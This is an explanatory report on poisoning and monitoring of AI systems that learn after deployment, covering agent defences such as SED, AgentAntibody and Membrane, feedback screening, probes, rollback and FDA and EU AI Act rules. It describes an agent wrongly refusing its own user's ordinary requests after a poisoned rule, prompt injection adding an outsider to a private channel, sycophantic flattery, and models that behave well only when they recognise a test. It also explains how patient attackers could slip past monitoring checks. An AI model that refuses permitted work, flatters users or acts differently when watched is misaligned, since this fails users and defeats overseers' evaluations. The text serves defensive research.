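WAPP also scores each rule by how much evidence supports it. The username rule that blocked 28 of 43 people had a high score because plenty of traffic supported it. An operator therefore has to replay realistic legitimate requests through a new rule before turning it on. All the results come from three test applications with simulated traffic, so a busy commercial site might see different rates of poisoning and wrongful blocking.

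### An agent defence that learns too broad a rule

Defences for language-model agents have begun to write their own rules too. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied one called SED, or Self-Evolving Defense. It learns in four steps:

1. The agent carries out a task, and a language model acting as judge reviews the record.
2. If the judge finds that the agent did something harmful, another step writes a general rule against it.
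3. SED stores the rule in a persistent memory.
4. In later tasks, SED retrieves relevant rules and gives them to the agent.

The attack works even when the information about what happened is accurate. In a simulated office chat system, an instruction hidden in material the agent read told it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly classed this as harmful. The agent should have learned to ignore membership requests that come from untrusted text. Instead, SED often wrote a broader rule that treated adding people as dangerous in itself, so the agent later refused when its own user asked it to add someone.

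The main tests used the Nemotron model as the agent and consisted of ten runs with the poisoned episode and ten without. Each run included five legitimate requests to add or invite people and four unrelated tasks.

| | Without the poisoned episode | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to add or invite people completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Runs with at least one wrongful refusal | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

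In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, the agent completed 52% of the membership requests, compared with 36% in the first. The size of the loss is uncertain, but every poisoned run in both batches had at least one wrongful refusal. The defence still stopped all 60 attempts to repeat the original kind of attack, so a test that measured only security would have missed the wrongful refusals.

One episode was enough to create the rule, and further episodes did not broaden it. Later harmless use weakened the effect, and the agent recovered to completing about 60% to 65% of the membership requests. But the rule stayed in memory, and the agent still did worse on requests to add several people at once.

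The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Nemotron did so in 15 of 16 trials and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 ignored the instructions they saw, so SED had nothing to learn from. This limits the attack, but the agents that most need such a defence are also the ones an attacker can use to poison it.

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks on SED, and all failed. In one, they placed fake logs and receipts in the agent's material to make the judge conclude that harm had occurred. The judge was right in all ten cases, apparently because it assessed what the agent had done and ignored the claims in the fake records.

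It was less reliable with sensitive but legitimate actions. In separate tests without an attacker, it sometimes classed adding an internal colleague as harmful, and this mistake could produce the same kind of rule. The researchers did not measure how often this happened.

### Ways to keep a learned rule narrow

One remedy is to give SED a similar legitimate request when it writes a rule. If the harmful example is an email telling the agent to add an outsider, the legitimate one might be a user's request to add a colleague. On Nemotron, this raised the completion rate for membership requests from 52% to 82%.

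The other remedy is to test each rule before SED saves it. The test generates eight legitimate requests of the same general type and checks whether the rule would block them. It also looks for any condition in the rule about who made the request. If the rule is too broad, the test sends it back for rewriting, up to twice, and confirms that the new version still catches the original attack.

With this check, Nemotron completed 88% of the membership requests. The difference from 82% is too small to show that one remedy is better. gpt-oss-120b completed 44% with the poisoned defence, 72% with the legitimate example and 60% with the check.

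Neither remedy fully solved the problem. In some of the remaining refusals, the stored rule correctly exempted requests from the user, but the agent applied it too cautiously. An administrator would not have found this fault by reading the rule.

### AgentAntibody and user confirmation

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts when a defence may learn. The system creates a new rule only after a user confirms that an attack got through. If the user reports a wrongful block, the system narrows the rule responsible. It treats a block that nobody comments on as weak evidence, which cannot change how sensitive the rule is or how the system responds.

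Confirmation would help when SED's judge mistakes a colleague's invitation for an attack, because the user could say that nothing was wrong. It would not stop Noor and Jiang's attack, in which an outsider really did get into a private channel. An honest user would confirm the intrusion, and the system could still learn too broad a rule from it. Other parts of AgentAntibody are more relevant to that attack, since each rule includes exceptions for legitimate cases and users' complaints can add more.

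AgentAntibody also tries to limit the damage a rule can do, for example by blocking only one recipient or asking the user to confirm a particular action. In a test on office, travel, banking and chat tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the system let through 3.8% of attacks, and the agent completed 57.5% of its legitimate tasks while under attack. When the researchers made the system abandon the whole task whenever a rule matched, attack success fell to 2.8%, but task completion fell to 13.8%.

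These experiments did not test resistance to poisoning. The confirmations came from the benchmark's correct answers, with at most ten reports of missed attacks and ten of wrongful blocks in each setting. Real users may miss an attack, confirm one that did not happen or get tired of being asked. Weng and colleagues keep a separate set of rules for each user, so a company that shared one set among its staff would have to decide whose confirmations to accept.

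### Why Membrane lost less to poisoning

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller losses from poisoning. The system it describes guards a language model against harmful requests. Each entry in the system's memory contains one set of conditions for blocking a request and another for allowing similar harmless ones. In the poisoning test, the researchers trained the memory on clean examples, then added false feedback at a rate of 10% or 20%.

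Some of the false feedback marked harmful requests as safe, to get them accepted. At 20%, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. In a separate test, false feedback marked safe requests as harmful, and wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. As with SED, the false feedback harmed honest users more than it weakened security.

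An attacker who could write entries directly into the memory raised the rate of wrongful refusals to 32.1%. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight stopped the system from retrieving the poisoned ones, and the rate returned to 10.8%.

The results differ from SED's partly because they were measured differently. Choi and colleagues averaged refusals over many kinds of harmless request, while the 36% for SED covers only the kind of request its new rule addressed. With the four unrelated tasks included, the poisoned agent completed 58 of 90 tasks, or 64%. In a real office, the average could hide the problem almost completely. Suppose 30 of 1,000 daily requests involve adding someone to a channel and the agent refuses 19 of them. The overall refusal rate rises by only 1.9 percentage points, although almost two-thirds of the requests to add someone fail.

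Membrane's design probably also helps. Its entries state both what to allow and what to block, and SED improved when Noor and Jiang gave it a legitimate example to show what to allow. In the false-feedback tests, Membrane retrieved poisoned entries for at most 7.5% of requests, and a second check removed more than a third of those. SED's broad rule, by contrast, was highly relevant to every later request to add someone.

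The poisoning also differed in that Membrane received false feedback, which can conflict with the clean examples already in its memory, while SED generated the rule itself from a real attack. Giving less weight to unvetted entries might not have caught that rule, because it came through the defence's normal learning process.

These explanations are tentative because the two defences were tested against different attacks. Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on agent tasks, where it wrongly refused 7% to 14% of the legitimate ones, but they ran the poisoning tests only on requests to a language model without tools. A direct comparison would expose Membrane to a genuine attack like the one that misled SED and count refusals among the legitimate requests that most resemble it.

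## How learning after deployment is monitored

A company whose product learns from its users cannot inspect every rating or edit by hand, so it has to build checks into each update. A careful update goes through seven steps:

1. The company records each learning signal, such as a rating, and its source.
2. It screens the signals for signs of manipulation.
3. It trains a candidate model on the signals that remain.
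4. It tests the candidate against fixed probes, a set of test cases that stays the same from one version to the next.
5. It releases the candidate to a small share of users.
6. It watches how the candidate behaves.
7. If something goes wrong, it restores the old version.

Each step is common practice somewhere or has been proposed by researchers, but no agreed standard requires the whole sequence. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked standards to monitor against.

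### Recording and screening the signals

Zhang, Wang and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that learns from ratings which flight providers its users prefer. An attacker runs many automated accounts, which give five stars whenever the assistant picks one expensive scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate one. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), they propose three kinds of evidence for detecting this:

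- **Feedback events.** The company stores each rating with the account's level of authority, how fast it submits ratings, and a score for how unusual the rating is.
- **Shifts within a group.** It compares each group's ratings with an earlier baseline. A 400% rise in five-star ratings for one tool, all from one region, would be suspicious.
- **Timing.** Ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals probably come from a script.

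These checks would catch a crude attack, but a patient attacker could avoid them. In the experiments on small models, 200 hostile examples were enough to make a model favour a false claim. Someone who spread 200 ratings over 20 days and ten regions would add only one rating per region per day. Honest users can also trigger the checks, for example when an airline opens a new route and many people in one city rate it in the same week.

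Some learning signals come from software instead of ratings. In another of the paper's examples, a coding agent chooses software libraries based on how often they have worked, and an attacker sends false reports that the secure ones failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the reports that users' software sent with those the company received, and checking whether one customer sent most of the failure reports.

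They also suggest checking whether less safe answers earn higher rewards. This check can reveal a biased reward even when every user is sincere, but it needs a separate measure of safety. OpenAI had no release test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o, so it could not have checked whether more flattering answers earned higher rewards.

The paper argues for monitoring but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many attacks these signals would catch or how many false alarms they would cause. The log should link each rating to the checkpoint that produced the answer and the update that used the rating, so that the company can tell which versions were trained on ratings from a dishonest account.

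### Training and testing a candidate

During training, the company can record who started the job, which data it used and which settings they chose. It can also sign the finished weights cryptographically, so that its servers reject a file someone has swapped. A signature does not protect against poisoned ratings, because the company's own approved process produces the bad model and signs it.

Zhang and colleagues propose also measuring how far the weights moved and flagging unusually large or concentrated changes. The usual measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Flagging by size can miss a harmful lesson that needs only a small change, and can flag a useful lesson that needs a large one.

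Fixed probes test behaviour directly. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers. It edits labelled examples according to rules about how each edit should affect the classifier's answer, and stores the test set with a cryptographic hash, which reveals any later alteration. It runs the same set on every version of the classifier. In a preliminary evaluation with four model versions, it flagged 16 losses in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

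The number of probes determines how small a loss the company can detect. Suppose the old model passes 99% of probes and the company wants to notice a fall to 97%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching a real fall. The failure rates are p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.03, and the number of probes is

n = [ (1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the values from the normal distribution for a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. The answer is about 370. NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives this kind of formula from an approximation, and NIST advises using at least 500 cases for such a test when the failure rate is 1%. An exact calculation gives about 390 probes, with an alarm at eight or more failures.

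A check with a 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a model that changes twice a year, but on Cursor's five-hour cycle it would stop a good update about once every four days.

Probes may miss a change confined to one subject. If 0.1% of users' questions concern that subject and the company draws 370 probes at random from all users' questions, there is a 69% chance that no probe concerns it. The model could then give a false answer every time someone asks about the subject and still pass. The company can add probes on sensitive subjects and on any subject that appears unusually often in the new training data, but an attacker may pick one that nobody thought to test.

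### Small losses that add up

Suppose a company blocks any update that scores more than 0.5 points below the previous version. If twenty updates in a row each lose 0.3 points, all twenty pass, and a model that started at 99% ends up at 93%.

The limit fails because it compares each update with the previous version. A second limit, measured against the original version, would solve this. If the company allowed a total loss of one percentage point, it would block the fourth update, which would bring the loss to 1.2 points. The company also needs enough probes to measure such small losses. By the same formula, detecting a single fall from 99% to 98.7% takes about 10,600 probes.

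Medical researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that running a separate statistical test on each update does not prevent it, because the errors of the individual tests accumulate. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly under simple approval policies with no guaranteed error rate. Two policies that controlled the error rate across the series of updates limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes. But according to the 2020 paper, such guarantees hold only if the data keep coming from the same source in the same proportions, which often doesn't happen once a product is in use.

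The original version is also an imperfect reference. A travel assistant's probes may include an airline that has since closed, and a model that has correctly learned of the closure would fail those probes. Someone has to revise the probes, and each revision makes the old and new scores harder to compare.

### Releasing the candidate to a few users

Stored test cases cannot fully predict how a model will behave in use. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes two ways to limit the risk. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes live requests, but users never see its answers. Engineers can find crashes, high costs and strange outputs, but they cannot see how users react. In a canary release, a small share of users receive the new version's answers, and engineers compare its quality, speed and cost with those of the old version.

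A canary release can easily miss rare harms. If a product handles 100,000 conversations a day and 1% of them go to the new version, a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of appearing on the first day. After full release, it would appear about ten times a day. A canary release also gives a misleading result when users like the fault, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery.

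Problems can be hard to recognise even after everyone has the new version. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*, the company adds that its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

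In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained of poor quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes had each affected different users on a different schedule, so people described very different symptoms. The underlying model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the company had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

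Neither case involved an attack or learning from users. But a poisoned update that affected only some conversations could produce the same scattered complaints. Checking only the weights would have missed the Claude Code problem.

### Why confidence and inputs need their own monitors

If the company recorded only whether each probe was answered correctly, it would miss an update that raised all the lender's confidence scores above the threshold. It should therefore also store the candidate's confidence on each probe and compare it with accuracy in each confidence bin, as in the usual test of calibration.

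The company may not yet know which answers were right on live cases, but it can still track the share of cases above the threshold. If the lender's model suddenly decides 95% of applications itself instead of 80%, someone should find out why. For language models, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing how certain an answer sounds with the strength of the evidence the system retrieved.

Inputs need a separate monitor because fixed probes cannot show that the users have changed. Suppose a lender's model is right about 98% of salaried applicants and 90% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed share rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy falls from 97.2% to 94.8%, although the model and its probe score have not changed.

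One measure of such a shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current mix of inputs, P, and a baseline mix, Q:

KL = Σ P(group) · ln( P(group) / Q(group) )

For the lender, this measure is 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6·ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.31. It would be zero if the mix had stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues propose applying the same measure to the embeddings of users' requests to language models.

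An input monitor has the opposite weakness to the probes. If the same kinds of applicants start repaying their loans less often, the inputs look normal even though the model's predictions have become less accurate.

### When the right answers arrive late

Detecting a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers requires real outcomes, which often arrive late. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

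*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the delay before outcomes are known by separating measures that need those outcomes from measures that don't. Accuracy and other measures that depend on right answers lag by the length of the delay, while those that depend only on inputs or elapsed time are current. If outcomes take 180 days and a lender updates its model every week, today's accuracy figure describes a model about 25 updates old.

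Checks on the inputs can catch a broken data feed at once, for instance when every loan applicant's income suddenly reads zero, but they will not catch false records that look plausible. To catch those, the lender could pay staff to verify a random sample of recent cases early, or use a quicker substitute for the final outcome, such as a missed first payment. A substitute can mislead if it measures something different from the final outcome, and once the model learns from it, an attacker has a reason to manipulate it.

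### Why a drift alarm does not identify an attack

A drift detector raises an alarm when recent data differ from earlier data by more than chance would explain. One common method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and discards the older part when it differs significantly from the newer part.

The lender's detector receives only a list of right and wrong predictions, which could look the same after a recession as after a fraud ring has falsified repayment records. If the lists are the same, no improvement to the detector's statistics can tell the two causes apart. The lender needs to know the cause because it should retrain on the recent data after a recession, but retraining on falsified records would complete the attack.

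Attackers can make the causes harder to separate. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes poisoned data that imitate a new pattern, so that a system able to label only a limited number of examples labels the attacker's. Attackers can also add poisoned data during a real change to contradict the legitimate data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) points out that most detectors are built on the assumption that change is unrelated to the model they protect. An attacker who studies the model and adapts to it breaks that assumption, and may manipulate the detector too.

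Evidence from outside the detector can help distinguish false records from a real change in borrowers' behaviour. The lender could check 200 of the recent repayment records against bank statements. If many are false, it should stop the model from learning from their source. If they are accurate, borrowers' behaviour has probably changed. Where the records came from can also help, since a recession affects many unrelated borrowers, while false records may come from a few accounts or one supplier.

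### Restoring the old version

Rollback works even when nobody yet knows the cause of a problem. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) gives a small example from a system that repeatedly retrains language models to fix their errors. When the system added 17 training examples to correct two remaining failures, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. The system went back to the earlier version instead of trying to repair the new one with more data.

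To roll back a model, a company has to restore more than its weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends recording everything a model depends on, including data transformations and search indexes, and restoring all of it together. Otherwise the old model may receive inputs in a format it never learned. An assistant would also keep reading any poisoned notes in its memory if only its weights were restored.

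The company must also choose the right version to restore. After the twenty small losses, going back one version recovers only 0.3 points. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored a version that was also sycophantic.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested whether caution of this kind is worth its cost. Their system, RAR, can continue, retrain, alert a person or roll back. It retrains only if a detector reports drift, enough right answers are available and the current model has measurably worsened. Each new model then has to pass a two-stage canary release. They scored RAR and six simpler policies as

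net utility = correct predictions − C_r · retrainings − C_a · alerts − C_b · rollbacks

where C_r, C_a and C_b are the costs of each action, measured in wrong predictions. By default, an alert cost 5% as much as retraining and a rollback 20%.

RAR did not match or beat the other policies everywhere, although the researchers had expected it to. When retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the canary stage, and with it the ability to roll back, improved the score on 11 of 13 data streams. On the stream designed to test corrupted data, RAR rolled back, but policies that only retrained scored higher. When retraining cost more, RAR beat three of the simpler policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of costs.

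These results suggest that safeguards can do more harm than the faults they prevent. They are weaker evidence about attacks, because the corrupted data did not come from an adversary and the experiments counted every wrong prediction equally. A bank would lose far more from approving one very large fraudulent loan than from an ordinary error.

### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, collects the problems that practitioners face when monitoring AI systems after release. It was published on 9 March 2026, according to NIST's *New Report*.

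The authors began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly with suggestions from three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for federal agencies, outside experts and members of NIST's AI Consortium. They put total attendance at more than 250, although the figures they list for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. The final version has six categories:

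| Category | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure provides consistent service |
| Human factors | Whether its outputs are good and people can understand how it works |
| Security | Whether it is vulnerable to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and other rules |
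| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects benefit people |

Participants discussing drift asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how large a deviation should trigger a review. One asked how drift monitoring changes when operators respond to problems more quickly. This matters for a model that updates several times a day because each correction also changes the baseline for the next comparison.

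The only obstacle listed specifically under security is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, such as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test and so could pass every fixed probe. The summary of challenges does not list poisoned feedback as a separate problem.

Logging is difficult because the parts of a system often run on different machines and keep separate records. To trace one bad rating, an investigator may have to match records from the app, the training system and the release system. Logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

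Participants thought the field paid too little attention to feedback loops between people and AI systems. They also warned that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A company that trained on the survey responses would be learning from an unrepresentative group of users, even if nobody was dishonest.

The report summarizes what practitioners and researchers said, so it can't show how common each problem is or which solutions work. The workshops were not recorded, and the quotations come from notes. The report's literature search ended in June 2025, before most of the published work on agent memory and rapid retraining. How often to monitor is one of its open questions.

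### Do safety evaluations expire?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that continual learning undermines pre-release testing. When a government institute tests a model and reports on its risks, the report is useful because the company then releases the same model with its weights frozen. If the weights keep changing during use, people are soon using a model that nobody has tested.

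The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Over six months, it might learn from security researchers' legitimate questions how to exploit software. It might also learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often, and it might learn to recognise the style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously during one. These changes could happen without an attacker, and continuous testing isn't a complete solution because the model could learn from the tests.

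The essay describes continual learning at scale as probably some way off, and assumes that companies still update models in separate, controlled steps. Its account of CodeBot's six months is a thought experiment, but agents that trained themselves have gradually lost their refusals, which is evidence for part of it.

Cursor's Composer is an intermediate case. It learns from live use, but each user gets a checkpoint with fixed weights, which Cursor has tested and can restore. The essay's concern about unclear boundaries between versions therefore does not apply, but its concern about outdated evaluations does, because a checkpoint may last only five hours. At that rate, a two-week outside evaluation would end about 67 checkpoints later. The tests Cursor has described for each release mainly cover coding performance, not safety.

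Evaluations can also become outdated when the model's weights stay the same. A memory of ordinary programming tasks made a coding agent refuse far fewer harmful requests, although the essay treats memory as a simpler problem because an operator can delete a harmful document. The Claude Code complaints came from changes to the product around the model. An evaluator would need to test the whole system and repeat the test whenever an important part changed.

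The essay offers four responses and describes none as fully developed. The first is a drift bound, a limit on how far a model may move from its evaluated state before someone has to evaluate it again. For a product with separate versions, this amounts to comparing each update with the original. The bound's usefulness depends on what the company measures. Chauvin and colleagues can detect a change as small as one training step from outside, but their test does not show whether the change is harmful. A bound on probe scores is more meaningful, but it misses changes on topics without probes.

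The second is a detailed log of what the model learned in use, so that investigators can later work out how its behaviour changed. This is easier when a product has separate versions, because the company can link each batch of signals to one checkpoint. Even a complete log would not show which of several thousand ratings caused a particular answer. To find out, the company might have to retrain the model without the suspect ratings and compare the results.

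Another proposal is to separate the stable parts of the model, which would contain its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. This assumes that developers can locate safety behaviour and keep it in one place. The coding agent came to refuse less often even though its memory was entirely separate from its weights. Separation would make the harmful part easier to remove, but it would not guarantee that the stable parts kept behaving as they did in the evaluation.

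The essay also suggests that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could show whether the mechanisms behind refusals remain intact after each update. Checking a few dozen known features might take less work than testing thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before behaviour changes. However, existing methods mostly describe a model at one moment, and the essay treats tracking features through training as an unsolved problem.

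Under the last proposal, continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour live instead of approving it once. At one release every five hours, there would be about 1,750 versions a year, far too many to review individually. Regulators could instead approve the company's update procedure and inspect its records. The certificate would then depend on the quality of the company's probes, and regulators would have to keep some probes of their own that the company had never seen.

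## Rules for changing an approved system: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Regulators usually approve a product based on test results, which can become outdated once the product learns. A regulator could require a new approval after every change, but then even useful corrections would have to wait for review. If it let companies change their products freely, the original approval would soon mean little.

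The United States and the European Union both let a company describe certain changes before approval and make them later without a new review. Other changes that affect safety or compliance need a new assessment.

### The US plan for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* traces the alternative, a predetermined change control plan, to a 2019 FDA discussion paper. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The manufacturer submits its plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both together.

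FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their impact. It also covers labelling and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The previous edition (2024) explains the same three parts in detail.

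The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data, accepting images from another scanner or improving results for one group of patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or software will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A local version can suit a hospital's own patients, but it may learn from less data, so anyone who can corrupt that hospital's records would control a larger share of the training set.

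The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets the pass marks in advance. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which helps catch small losses in performance that add up over successive updates. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it records the failure and does not release the update.

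The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with a hypothetical hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model has fewer false alarms and misses no more emergencies than the agreed margin allows, the manufacturer can release it. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

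The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

Another rule limits gradual change from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer of the new device must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under the plan. A later version can serve as the comparison only after FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

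### One device through a change

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe Fibresolve's first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. Their affiliations include IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

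Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the two models' results. If the extra information is missing, the system uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out). Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that any loss, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, could not exceed 10 percentage points. IMVARIA tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

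| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (83 patients with the disease) | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity (217 other patients) | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 passed. The 95% confidence intervals for the changes in sensitivity and specificity were −1.2 to +9.1 points and −0.5 to +3.7 points, respectively.

The improvement is uncertain. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was correct on eight of them and version 1 on two. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Neither version found more than 11.8% of cases among patients whose lungs still worked well.

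The study that supported version 1's authorisation used the same 300 patients. IMVARIA kept them out of the training data, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new independent test. Reusing the patients once may do little harm, but if a company tests update after update on them, its developers can gradually learn what passes. FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

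Fibresolve shows that a plan can allow a controlled change, but not whether a plan can control learning from use. IMVARIA trained version 2 on the same group of patients as version 1, so no hospital, doctor or attacker could influence the update through the device.

### How many devices have a plan

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The public documents included a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users for 72% of these plans, and left out at least one of these for the rest.

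*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two samples differ, and the results are hard to reconcile because the 2024 sample alone would account for almost two-thirds of the 43 plans. In both counts, most manufacturers have no plan. Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers are discouraging manufacturers from using them.

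No source here identifies an authorised device that learns without a person releasing each version. When the guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were "locked", so their algorithms could not change by themselves. Eglovitch, reporting the later count, does not say whether any of the 43 plans allows automatic updates. FDA is willing to consider plans that do, but regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers firmly limit what the software can change.

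Other countries may follow the US model. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators published its own final document on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) on 6 August 2026. The document covers only software changes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include models that assess people's creditworthiness, so the lender's model would qualify. They also include AI in medical devices that already need an outside safety assessment. General chatbots and coding assistants are usually not high-risk.

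Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article also covers two dangers of learning after release.

The first is a feedback loop, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. For example, a lender that refuses most self-employed applicants gets few repayment records from them, so its model has little data to correct the error. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and deal with any loops that remain.

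The article also covers deliberate interference. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and the poisoning of training data or of pre-trained components used in training.

The wording of Article 15 fits some attacks poorly. It describes adversarial examples as inputs that cause a model to make a mistake, but an attack on a model's confidence can leave every answer unchanged. Such an attack would probably fall under the broader duty to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs or performance. But a provider that fakes its own model's uncertainty is not a third party, and the accuracy it declares could still be true. It is also unclear whether someone with permission to rate answers becomes "unauthorised" by rating them dishonestly.

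Under Article 43(4), a system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

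Suppose the lender's documentation provides for monthly retraining on repayment records, with the same inputs and a maximum error rate. An update within those limits is a planned change. If the lender begins using the model to choose tenants, the model's purpose has changed and it needs a new assessment. Adding applicants' phone records as an unplanned input would require a new assessment only if it affected compliance, for example by making the model less accurate.

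For credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the list of planned changes, whereas medical devices normally go through an independent assessor. The Act requires the documentation to explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes, but does not prescribe tests in the detail that the FDA recommends.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after sale, following a written plan. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check whether it still complies. Some of the data may come from the organisations that use the system. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

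### Later dates and unfinished standards

The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Nobody has yet had to apply Article 15 to a poisoned credit model, so its meaning in practice is untested.

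Providers also need technical standards to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests. Under the Act, a system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for writing these standards. That October, a draft standard on quality management became the first to reach public consultation. The delay was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing later dates.

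### Drift and poisoning under each system

| | US change plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drift | FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance, and a plan can make drift a reason to retrain | The system must perform consistently, and the provider must monitor it |
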